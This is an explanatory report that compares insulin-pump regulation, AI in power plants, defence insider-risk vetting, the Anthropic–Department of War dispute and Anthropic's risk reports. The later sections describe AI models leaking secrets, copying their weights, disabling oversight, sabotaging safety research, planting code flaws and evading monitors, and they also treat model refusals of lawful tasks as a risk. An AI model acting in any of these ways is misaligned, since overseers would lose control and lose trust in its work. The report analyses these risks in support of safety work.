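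According to the label, wearers were not supposed to use the sensor readings to choose their own doses, although the software used the same readings to adjust basal insulin. The difference makes some sense, because the software's changes are small and it can correct them five minutes later, whereas nobody can take back a large bolus.

### Wider functions and wider groups of users

The 780G can give correction boluses without the user's confirmation. The FDA approved it in April 2023 (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2023). In the main US trial (Carlson and colleagues, 2022), 157 adolescents and adults used the new dosing software for about three months, and their time in the target glucose range rose from about 69% to 75%. Like the 670G trial, this trial had no control group and compared participants' results with their own earlier ones.

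The FDA approved younger users separately from new functions. It first approved the 670G for people aged 14 and over, then extended it to ages 7 to 13 in 2018. Innolitics lists a study of 105 children at nine sites for that extension. In 2020 the FDA approved a related pump, the 770G, for users as young as two. The 780G, which can do more, is approved only from age seven, so a record with one set of functions did not automatically carry over to the next.

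Even using a new kind of insulin with the 780G required approval. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) covers the addition of two more insulins, Fiasp and Lyumjev, to the list of those approved for the device in December 2025. Both act faster than older products, so the same command from the software can affect the wearer differently.

### What justified the trust

The trials alone could not have justified these approvals. Under the 3/n bound, observing no severe hypoglycaemia in 123 people over three months is compatible with a rate of up to 2.4% per person over that period, or roughly 10% a year. The trial also excluded people with two or more recent severe episodes, and every participant had a companion in the same building at night.

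The FDA could rely on more than the clean record. The task was narrow, and doctors already understood what insulin does. The 670G used the same hardware as an earlier pump. Each result was a number that a laboratory could check within minutes. The fallback was a fixed basal dose, which pumps had delivered for years.

As conditions of approval, the FDA (2016) also required Medtronic to run a further one-year controlled study, with progress reports every six months at first. Medtronic must also report within 30 days of learning that a pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Some near-misses are therefore reportable by law, whereas US agencies only ask AI developers to share theirs.

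Medtronic must tell the FDA each year how many pumps it has sold, so the agency can calculate a fault rate. Nobody has an equivalent figure for most AI agents. Medtronic must also submit changes for FDA review before making them if they affect safety or effectiveness, and the agency can withdraw approval if the company breaks its conditions. By contrast, an AI supplier can often replace the model behind an agent without outside approval.

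### Faults found later

The FDA trusted some parts of Medtronic's operation more than others. FDAnews' *Medtronic Gets Hefty Warning From Preapproval Inspection for MiniMed* (2013) reports that an inspection connected with the 530G pump led to a warning letter with 15 citations. The FDA sent the letter a week before approving the pump. MPO, a trade magazine for device manufacturers, reports that the conditions of approval required Medtronic to make manufacturing changes and follow up directly with patients.

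A more serious correction came in November 2019, about three years after the FDA approved the 670G, when Medtronic began recalling about 322,000 pumps, including the 670G. A ring that locks the insulin cartridge in place could break or go missing, which could cause the wrong dose. Medtronic had received reports of more than 2,000 injuries and one death, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The dosing software was not at fault. A trial of 123 people was unlikely to reveal a weakness like this, so the duty to report faults after approval was essential.

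In September 2022, the FDA also issued a security warning about the 670G and related pumps. An unauthorised person nearby could have gained access to the wireless link between a pump and its other components and changed how much insulin it delivered. The agency knew of no case of this happening. Medtronic advised users to turn off the remote bolus feature. This was graduated autonomy in reverse, since users gave up one convenient function and kept the rest.

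### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

The pump's software controls only the insulin rate, so an engineer can calculate the most harm it could cause. Suppose a wearer needs one unit of basal insulin an hour, each extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a separate device caps the rate at two units an hour. If the software wrongly delivers the maximum for 90 minutes, the wearer gets 1.5 extra units. Glucose would eventually fall from 120 to about 45 mg/dL, which is dangerous. With a cap of 1.5 units an hour, it would fall only to about 82.

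This calculation would be the same if a language model chose the dose, as long as the model could not change the cap. It doesn't require a theory of why the model might fail. There is no similar calculation for an agent that can send email, because the harm depends on the email's content and who believes it. A limit of 50 emails a day would slow down an agent that leaks documents, but the agent could still do serious harm with one email.

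The pump's inputs are narrower too. A faulty sensor can make it give the wrong dose, but it doesn't read messages, so nobody can manipulate it with a well-written one. It also can't detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, as a language model might. A wearer can see the effect of a bad dose within hours, while a company may not discover a bad contract change for a year.

The comparison works best for an AI agent that operates a machine through a few commands, each with a limit that something other than the agent enforces. It is much weaker for an agent that works across a whole company. An operator could divide that agent's job into functions and approve them separately, as the FDA did, but the open-ended functions would still have no calculable limit.

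### AI in a power station

For industrial plant, the main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with other US bodies and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as turbines, dams and water-treatment works. The advice is voluntary and covers both older predictive models and AI agents.

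Take a power station with a steam turbine that drives a generator. The table applies the principles to four of its tasks.

| Task | Suitable software | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the turbine down if it spins too fast | None of the AI systems | A separate safety device |
| Notice unusual vibration | A small predictive model near the machine | The control-room operator |
| Predict a generator failure 30 days ahead | A predictive model that reads plant data | The maintenance team |
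| Draft a repair order | A language model on the business network | The maintenance manager |

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, mainly because the models can invent plausible but false information. A model's answers are also hard to explain, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same readings might lead to different decisions. AI systems may also be too slow for plant controls that have strict timing requirements.

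The separate safety device in the table is an overspeed trip, which cuts off the steam when the turbine exceeds a set speed, often about 110% of normal. For a turbine that normally runs at 3,000 revolutions a minute, that would be about 3,300. The trip is an independent limit only if it has its own speed sensor and accepts no commands from the AI. If they shared a sensor, one fault could defeat both the trip and the AI's control of the turbine. If the AI could cancel the trip, the station would have the same weakness as the fictional company whose models cancelled an emergency call.

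### Data out, advice back in

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. At the power station, the turbine's vibration and temperature readings would go to the business network, where the language model would work on a copy. A hostile instruction in a supplier's manual might mislead the model, but it could not change the turbine's settings.

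The one-way connection protects the turbine better than it protects the data. CISA warns that network diagrams and safety documents remain valuable to attackers for years, so the plant should still limit what it exports. The model's advice also gets back into the plant through the staff. If the model recommends a higher vibration limit and a tired engineer enters it, the one-way connection does not prevent the change. The plant could require a second engineer to check any change to a safety limit against the manufacturer's figures before seeing the model's explanation.

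### Responsibility and manual control

"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, meaning the physical safety of people and property. They advise operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, but also acknowledge that problems can escalate before anyone notices. An operator cannot usefully approve an adjustment that takes effect in a fraction of a second. At the power station, it makes more sense for people to decide which settings the AI may adjust and by how much, and for automatic devices to enforce those limits.

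Staff also need a way to check the AI's output. CISA suggests training them to compare it with readings from other sensors, or with what they can see, hear and feel. An engineer who gets a warning about a bearing can measure its temperature separately before stopping the generator.

False alarms make this harder to keep up. The agencies recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks the generator once a day and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of days, or between three and four times a year. If the generator fails once in five years, then even if the model catches every failure, staff will see about 18 false alarms for each real one and could easily start to ignore them all.

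The agencies' generator example seems to understate the risk of missing a failure. In it, a fictional organisation wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the organisation has saved money by cutting back ordinary inspections.

If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA advises operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger that switch, and to include the steps for bypassing the AI in their safety procedures. The station could, for example, go back to its fixed inspection schedule whenever the predictive model loses a sensor. Like the pump's fixed basal dose, that schedule may be less efficient, but staff understand it.

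Manual control is a fallback only if somebody can still do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the necessary skills. Insulin-pump users face a similar problem, and participants in the 670G trial had to keep insulin and syringes or pens available in case the pump failed. The power station could schedule regular shifts without the AI, and postpone wider use of it if operators struggle.

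The principles also call for testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, and finally in the working plant. But the operator has to negotiate for much of what the FDA requires by law. CISA says suppliers should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and operators should keep control over switching AI features off. Without those terms in the contract, the station may learn about a fault only when it affects its own generator.

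### Crew override in spacecraft

NASA takes a similar position on automation in its human-rating requirements, which apply to spacecraft that carry its astronauts. The crew must be able to override higher-level software, including an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the override would directly cause a catastrophe. The exception matters for life support, because a mistaken command from a crew member can be as deadly as one from the software. On a mission to Mars, a radio message can take more than 20 minutes to arrive, so the crew could not wait for controllers on Earth to deal with a sudden loss of oxygen. In 2019, NASA selected HOME, a research institute led by the University of California, Davis, to study habitats that can find and repair their own faults, including when nobody is aboard. An empty habitat would be a good place to start giving software control of the air supply,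 because engineers could watch how it performed for months before a crew arrived.

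## Defence networks and weapons

Armed forces now give AI models access to secrets and equipment. In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that the US government vet those models much as it vets its own staff.

### The case for treating models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now have authorised access to classified networks and to the people who work on them, and that these models can take harmful actions nobody intended and may try to hide them. Most of the government's insider-risk rules cover only people, so existing programmes for detecting insider threats among staff do not cover models. The paper adds that models could therefore be a greater risk than people.

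Pistillo and colleagues match behaviours from laboratory tests to categories that security officers already use. A model that passed classified information to a journalist would commit a leak, the official term for a deliberate disclosure to the media. Disclosing the same information by mistake would be a spill. A model that copied its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) out of a government system might be guilty of theft of government property. The list also includes behaviours that would make any of these harder to stop, such as secretly gaining access to a restricted tool or disabling oversight. Human insiders have done similar things for decades without detection, and they give the example of Robert Hanssen, the senior FBI official who spied for Moscow.

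They make three recommendations:

- test each model adversarially, in the circumstances in which an agency will use it
- monitor it continuously, and promptly report and block misaligned actions
- add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring

The last of these matters most because it is the only one that still works after the other two have failed. It is also the vaguest, since the memorandum does not name the controls. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to define which behaviours disqualify a model from access, but they do not propose a list.

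### What the models can reach

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, sorts its cloud systems by impact level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. "Level 7" usually refers to systems classified above Secret, although the department's published cloud guide stops at level 6.

Official records support much of what the memorandum claims about access. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department, states that defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The government authorised Claude for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. The department has used Claude in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order reproduced in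 The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

For levels 6 and 7, Pistillo and colleagues write that models "are now deployed", but the title of the government release they cite refers to agreements to deploy them. At least one developer had already deployed its models, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first developer of frontier models to put them on classified government networks. The memorandum also repeats a report that developers used military data to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular use), but the 2025 Anthropic announcement it cites described this as planned work.

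There is less evidence about what the models are allowed to do once they are on a network. Staff can build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and use them with level 5 data. The memorandum shows that models are present on classified networks, but not whether they can send messages or change anything there. Its claim that models help identify and rank targets in live operations comes from press reports and think tanks.

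### How the government vets its staff

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and employment records. For Top Secret access, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

An adjudicator then weighs the results against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (2017), which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debts, alcohol and past handling of protected information. The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how recent any misconduct was and whether the applicant was honest about it, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

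Investigators used to repeat the background check on clearance holders only every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now searches criminal, financial and other records automatically for as long as someone holds a clearance. If a search turns up an arrest, for example, staff verify it and decide whether to help the employee, suspend the clearance or begin to revoke it. Clearance holders also need a work-related reason to see any particular file.

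The system sometimes fails. Hanssen passed it, as did Ana Montes, a defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on applying personnel security to AI, organisations still find human insiders hard to understand and manage after decades of effort.

### The same checks applied to a model

| Part of vetting | Nearest equivalent for a model | Main difference |
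|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Training records, earlier test results and vetting of the developer | The developer holds most of the records |
| Adjudicative guidelines | Tests of honesty, care with secrets and resistance to manipulation | About half the guidelines concern private life |
| Continuous vetting | Monitoring, and reports of what the same model did elsewhere | An update can replace the model overnight |
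| Revocation | Cancelled credentials and removal from the network | Removal is slow if many systems depend on the model |
| Criminal penalties | None | Only the developer has something to lose |

Investigators can vet the company that made a model, although they cannot interview neighbours about the model as they would about a person. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such a clearance is evidence that a company can protect secrets and is not under foreign control, but it is much weaker evidence about how the company's model will behave.

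Several of the guidelines apply to AI models with little change, including those on honesty, handling protected information and the use of computer systems. The guidelines ask about debts because a person in debt is easier to bribe or blackmail. A model has no debts, but it has a similar weakness, since outsiders can manipulate it through prompt injection. An agency can test for this directly by planting instructions in a thousand documents, whereas a credit report is only an indirect sign of whether somebody would take a bribe.

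The rule about doubt is harder to apply to models. An adjudicator can accept a little uncertainty about a person because almost all cleared people never betray anyone. There is no such base rate for models, which are few and change with each release. A finite test always leaves some doubt, as the 3/n bound shows, so a literal reading of the rule would keep every current model off classified networks. A more workable rule would state how much doubt is acceptable and limit the model's access to match.

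An error in vetting a model also has wider effects than an error in vetting a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil has reached more than 1.3 million users. If vetting wrongly clears one person in 10,000, clearing 1.3 million people lets in about 130 unreliable ones, each with one person's access. All 1.3 million users would be working with an unreliable model if vetting wrongly cleared a single model that serves the whole platform.

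Monitoring carries over well from employees to models, and is probably easier with a model, because an agency can record every prompt and action. Searches of outside records, which can reveal an employee's arrest, also have a useful equivalent in reports of incidents involving the same model elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and an agency using that model would have wanted to know the same day. Such notice depends on developers reporting promptly, which the American guidance on AI incidents mostly leaves voluntary.

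Revoking access works better for a model than for an analyst in one respect, because a dismissed analyst still remembers the secrets. A model does not retain what it has read once the agency deletes its working files, unless the agency has fine-tuned the model on that material, in which case the weights may contain secrets. But an agency can only revoke access that it controls. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer whom Pistillo and colleagues include among their insider cases, refused to hand over the passwords to much of San Francisco's network. For the same reason, no AI agent should hold the only credentials to any system.

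Removing a model is also slow when an organisation relies on it. After the Department of War decided in March 2026 that Claude was a security risk, it allowed 180 days for removal. An agency could prepare by testing a replacement before it needs one.

### Whether the two risks are indistinguishable

Pistillo and colleagues are right that a leaked war plan does the same damage whoever leaks it, which is a good reason to include models in the insider-risk programme. But "functionally indistinguishable" is a poor guide to designing the programme. A model has no private life to investigate and no fear of prison to deter it, so the government would need to spend more on tests and enforced limits.

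An agency should not assume that a more capable model is a safer insider. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that better capabilities help a system that is merely incompetent but can make a misaligned one more harmful. Similarly, extra training helps a careless clerk but makes a spy more dangerous.

The memorandum concentrates on leaks, theft and sabotage. An article in Lawfare raises a different problem in intelligence agencies, which rely on AI systems to help interpret information. A model that consistently underrated one kind of warning sign would disclose nothing and break no rule, so the problem would not appear in an audit log. Human analysts also have blind spots, which agencies address by having separate teams examine the same question. Those teams are no longer independent if they all use the same model.

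*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that few security professionals give much thought to AI, and that few AI specialists give much thought to insiders.

### The American rules on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

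A commander can exercise judgement without approving each shot, by choosing beforehand where and when to activate a weapon and against what kind of target. For example, a ship's captain might switch on an automatic gun only while missiles are approaching and no friendly aircraft are near.

The directive also requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work. These requirements are hard to meet with the large neural networks behind current AI models. According to CNAS, engineers cannot learn what such a network will do just by inspecting it, and predicting its behaviour is harder when an enemy uses deception.

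Most US autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before development. Before it enters service, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. These steps are much more specific than the cyber agencies' advice on AI agents.

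The directive does not cover cyber tools, and it exempts some weapons from the senior review. These include certain defensive weapons that people supervise, such as those that protect a base or a ship from missiles, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve could therefore escape the review, even if the officer approves hundreds a day and has stopped reading them. The same approval fatigue occurs with coding agents, but here it could lead to deaths.

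In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Under such a contract, a supplier cannot forbid a lawful use even if it thinks its model isn't ready for it. The decision to use the model that way then depends entirely on the department's own tests and reviews.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery is a ground-based air-defence unit that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire on them automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar.

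The British inquiry found several causes. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People were in charge throughout, but the officer's order had an effect the officer did not intend.

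The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 batteries, creating millions of chances for a mistake.

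Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. By the 3/n bound, showing that the rate was no worse than this would have taken about 61,500 test flights without a loss, 1.5 times the number of sorties coalition aircraft flew in the war. No test programme could have included enough flights to justify the operators' trust through experience alone.

They also had specific reasons for doubt. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had revealed the tendency to misclassify aircraft, and that neither the software nor the training had dealt with it adequately. The army had this evidence, but the crew, who had one minute to decide, did not have it in a usable form.

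The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. More control helps only if operators also have independent information, such as radio contact with other units or a separate radar picture, because an operator who sees only the system's own label for a target has little basis for rejecting it. Under Directive 3000.09, a Patriot-like system that defends a base under human supervision can still be exempt from senior review, though not from the testing requirements.

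### Two-person control and nuclear decisions

The US military applies a strict form of separation of duties to nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Officers in a second launch centre normally have to agree as well. People in these posts also undergo continuing medical and behavioural checks.

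The two-person rule guards against an unauthorised launch, not a bad decision by the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. It works because two people are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Replacing one of them with an AI model would weaken that protection if outsiders could manipulate the model or if its developer had made an undetected error. The rule can also lose much of its value with both officers in place if they rely on the same AI system to confirm that an order is genuine, because one error in that system could mislead them both.

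Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

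These are political commitments, and no inspector checks compliance. The 2022 American text covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement with China covers only the decision. A false alarm in September 1983 shows why this difference matters. A Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If a model had filtered the data and presented only a confident summary, a human would still have made the decision but might have had no reason to doubt the alarm.

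### The supplier as insider

A model's developer also has a kind of insider access, because it decides what the model learns before any customer receives it. In 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic had a bitter dispute over this.

The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The talks failed, and on March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

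Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be operating a black box "controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that in December 2025 the company had said the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander could reasonably refuse to wait for such a call.

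Anthropic replied that it could not interfere. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued to the appeals court that it loses access once the department deploys Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut the evidence for this. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a contract.

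The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government said it was concerned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

| How a supplier could interfere | Evidence in the Anthropic case | What protects the customer |
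|---|---|---|
| Switch off or alter a running model | Undisputed that Anthropic cannot do this | Running the model where the supplier has no access |
| Deliver a new version with hidden faults | Possible in principle, but no evidence of a plan | Testing each version, keeping the old one and having a second supplier |
| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Some refusals had occurred, and Anthropic had since dealt with them | Testing the tasks beforehand and agreeing the limits in writing |

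Hidden faults are a danger with any supplier, even though the department and its contractors test each new Claude model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model, so excluding Anthropic leaves the same technical problem with the remaining suppliers.

Refusals are easier to test for, because a model that refuses openly also refuses in tests. If a model refuses none of 3,000 realistic requests, its refusal rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the 3/n bound. The best-known refusals in this case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the more restricted commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security users.

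### Two courts, two definitions

On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. Section 3252, the statute at issue, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that the statute covers covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found it hard to reconcile the alleged danger with the government's conduct. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

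On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, the majority considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation, even without a bad motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

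ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing in a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* that a supplier does not become a supply chain risk by enforcing its limits openly and honestly.

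Like the usual definition of insider risk, the appeals court's reading does not require malice. But it could cover nearly every AI supplier, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A designation on that basis therefore does little to identify which suppliers are likely to do harm.

Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A force that plans around a tool needs to know that the tool will work when needed. This is a sound reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, and it does not require a finding that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

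Seventeen former national security officials have warned that the ruling will discourage developers from adding safeguards. They also argued that the department announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The timing supports their second argument. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, but the department wrote its risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

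### The position in November 2026

On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

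Until then, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. Asked why the company was a risk, he cited its terms of service rather than sabotage. He said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which the department and its contractors need.

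## Anthropic's risk reports and outside checks on them

The Department of War could test each new version of Claude, but only Anthropic knows how it trained the model and what the model does inside the company. Since 2025, Anthropic has described some of this in risk reports. These are a form of safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

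### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the model would lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for models with dangerous abilities, did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, so the company could practise with little at stake. However, the pilot did not show what Anthropic would have done if it had found a higher risk.

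*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60-page safety case covered nine routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that current models could "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Arguing that Opus 4 was too weak to do damage was therefore not enough, and Anthropic also had to argue that the model was unlikely to try and that the company's controls would probably stop it.

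Such reports go out of date quickly. The pilot report used evidence only up to August 20, 2025, more than two months before Anthropic finished writing it. In 2026 the company cut the gap to 30 days, but released a new model, Claude Opus 5, during that time.

### What Claude could reach, and the routes to harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, uses evidence up to July 15. Its section on misalignment focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 externally. Keeping the model internal protects the public from its misuse but does little about insider risk, because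 a model may have its widest access inside the company that made it.

Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. For one task, described below, the company also let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code. Few human employees have both this much access and this much output.

Anthropic considers eight routes by which a model in this position could contribute to a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups them in pairs:

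| Target | What a misaligned model might do |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Do deliberately poor work across many projects, or undermine a particular one |
| Future models | Plant flaws in code, or alter training data, to help later misaligned models |
| Control of the model | Copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic |
| Other organisations | Undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government |

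Most of these take time to cause harm. A model that leaks a contract does its damage at once, but one that weakens safety research might cause no visible harm until a later, more dangerous model passes a test it should have failed.

### How the argument works

Anthropic breaks the risk into parts and argues that each is small. In the reconstruction in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the risk from each kind of misalignment is roughly:

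chance that it exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, most of which support a rating for one of these factors. It distinguishes misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which appears in all kinds of situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some.

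| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (claim 4) | Low, combined with chance (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

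In Claims 7 and 8, which cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic argues that its list of routes is good enough and that nobody is likely to have deliberately engineered misalignment. The LessWrong post calls both arguments unsatisfying and summarises the first as "we tried our best".

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. It supports most of the other claims because, if it is true, a lack of bad behaviour in tests and records is good evidence that the models are well behaved. Several of the low ratings could therefore be wrong at once if Claim 1 is false.

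As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a severe hidden misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss it. The chance of both is 0.4%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that claim 1 is false, in which case the two figures rise to 20% and 90%, and the chance of both rises to 18%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 18%, or about 1.3%. That is about three times the first answer, and most of it comes from the unlikely case in which claim 1 is false.

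### Measurement and judgement

Each step combines observations with a judgement about what they mean:

| Step | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No strong covert capabilities | What the models did in tests and in use | They have no greater ability that they did not show |
| Known misalignment does little harm | Misbehaviour found so far | The models were only trying too hard to complete their tasks |
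| No severe pervasive misalignment | Earlier models, experiments, a review of training and an alignment assessment | The new models resemble the earlier ones |
| Little harm from context-dependent misalignment | Much the same evidence, which is weaker here | Current models could not get enough steps right to cause a catastrophe |
| Safeguards would catch most problems | Results from monitoring, and tests of it | A misaligned model would make several attempts |
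| The routes are complete and nobody engineered a fault | Little direct evidence | Nearly all of it |

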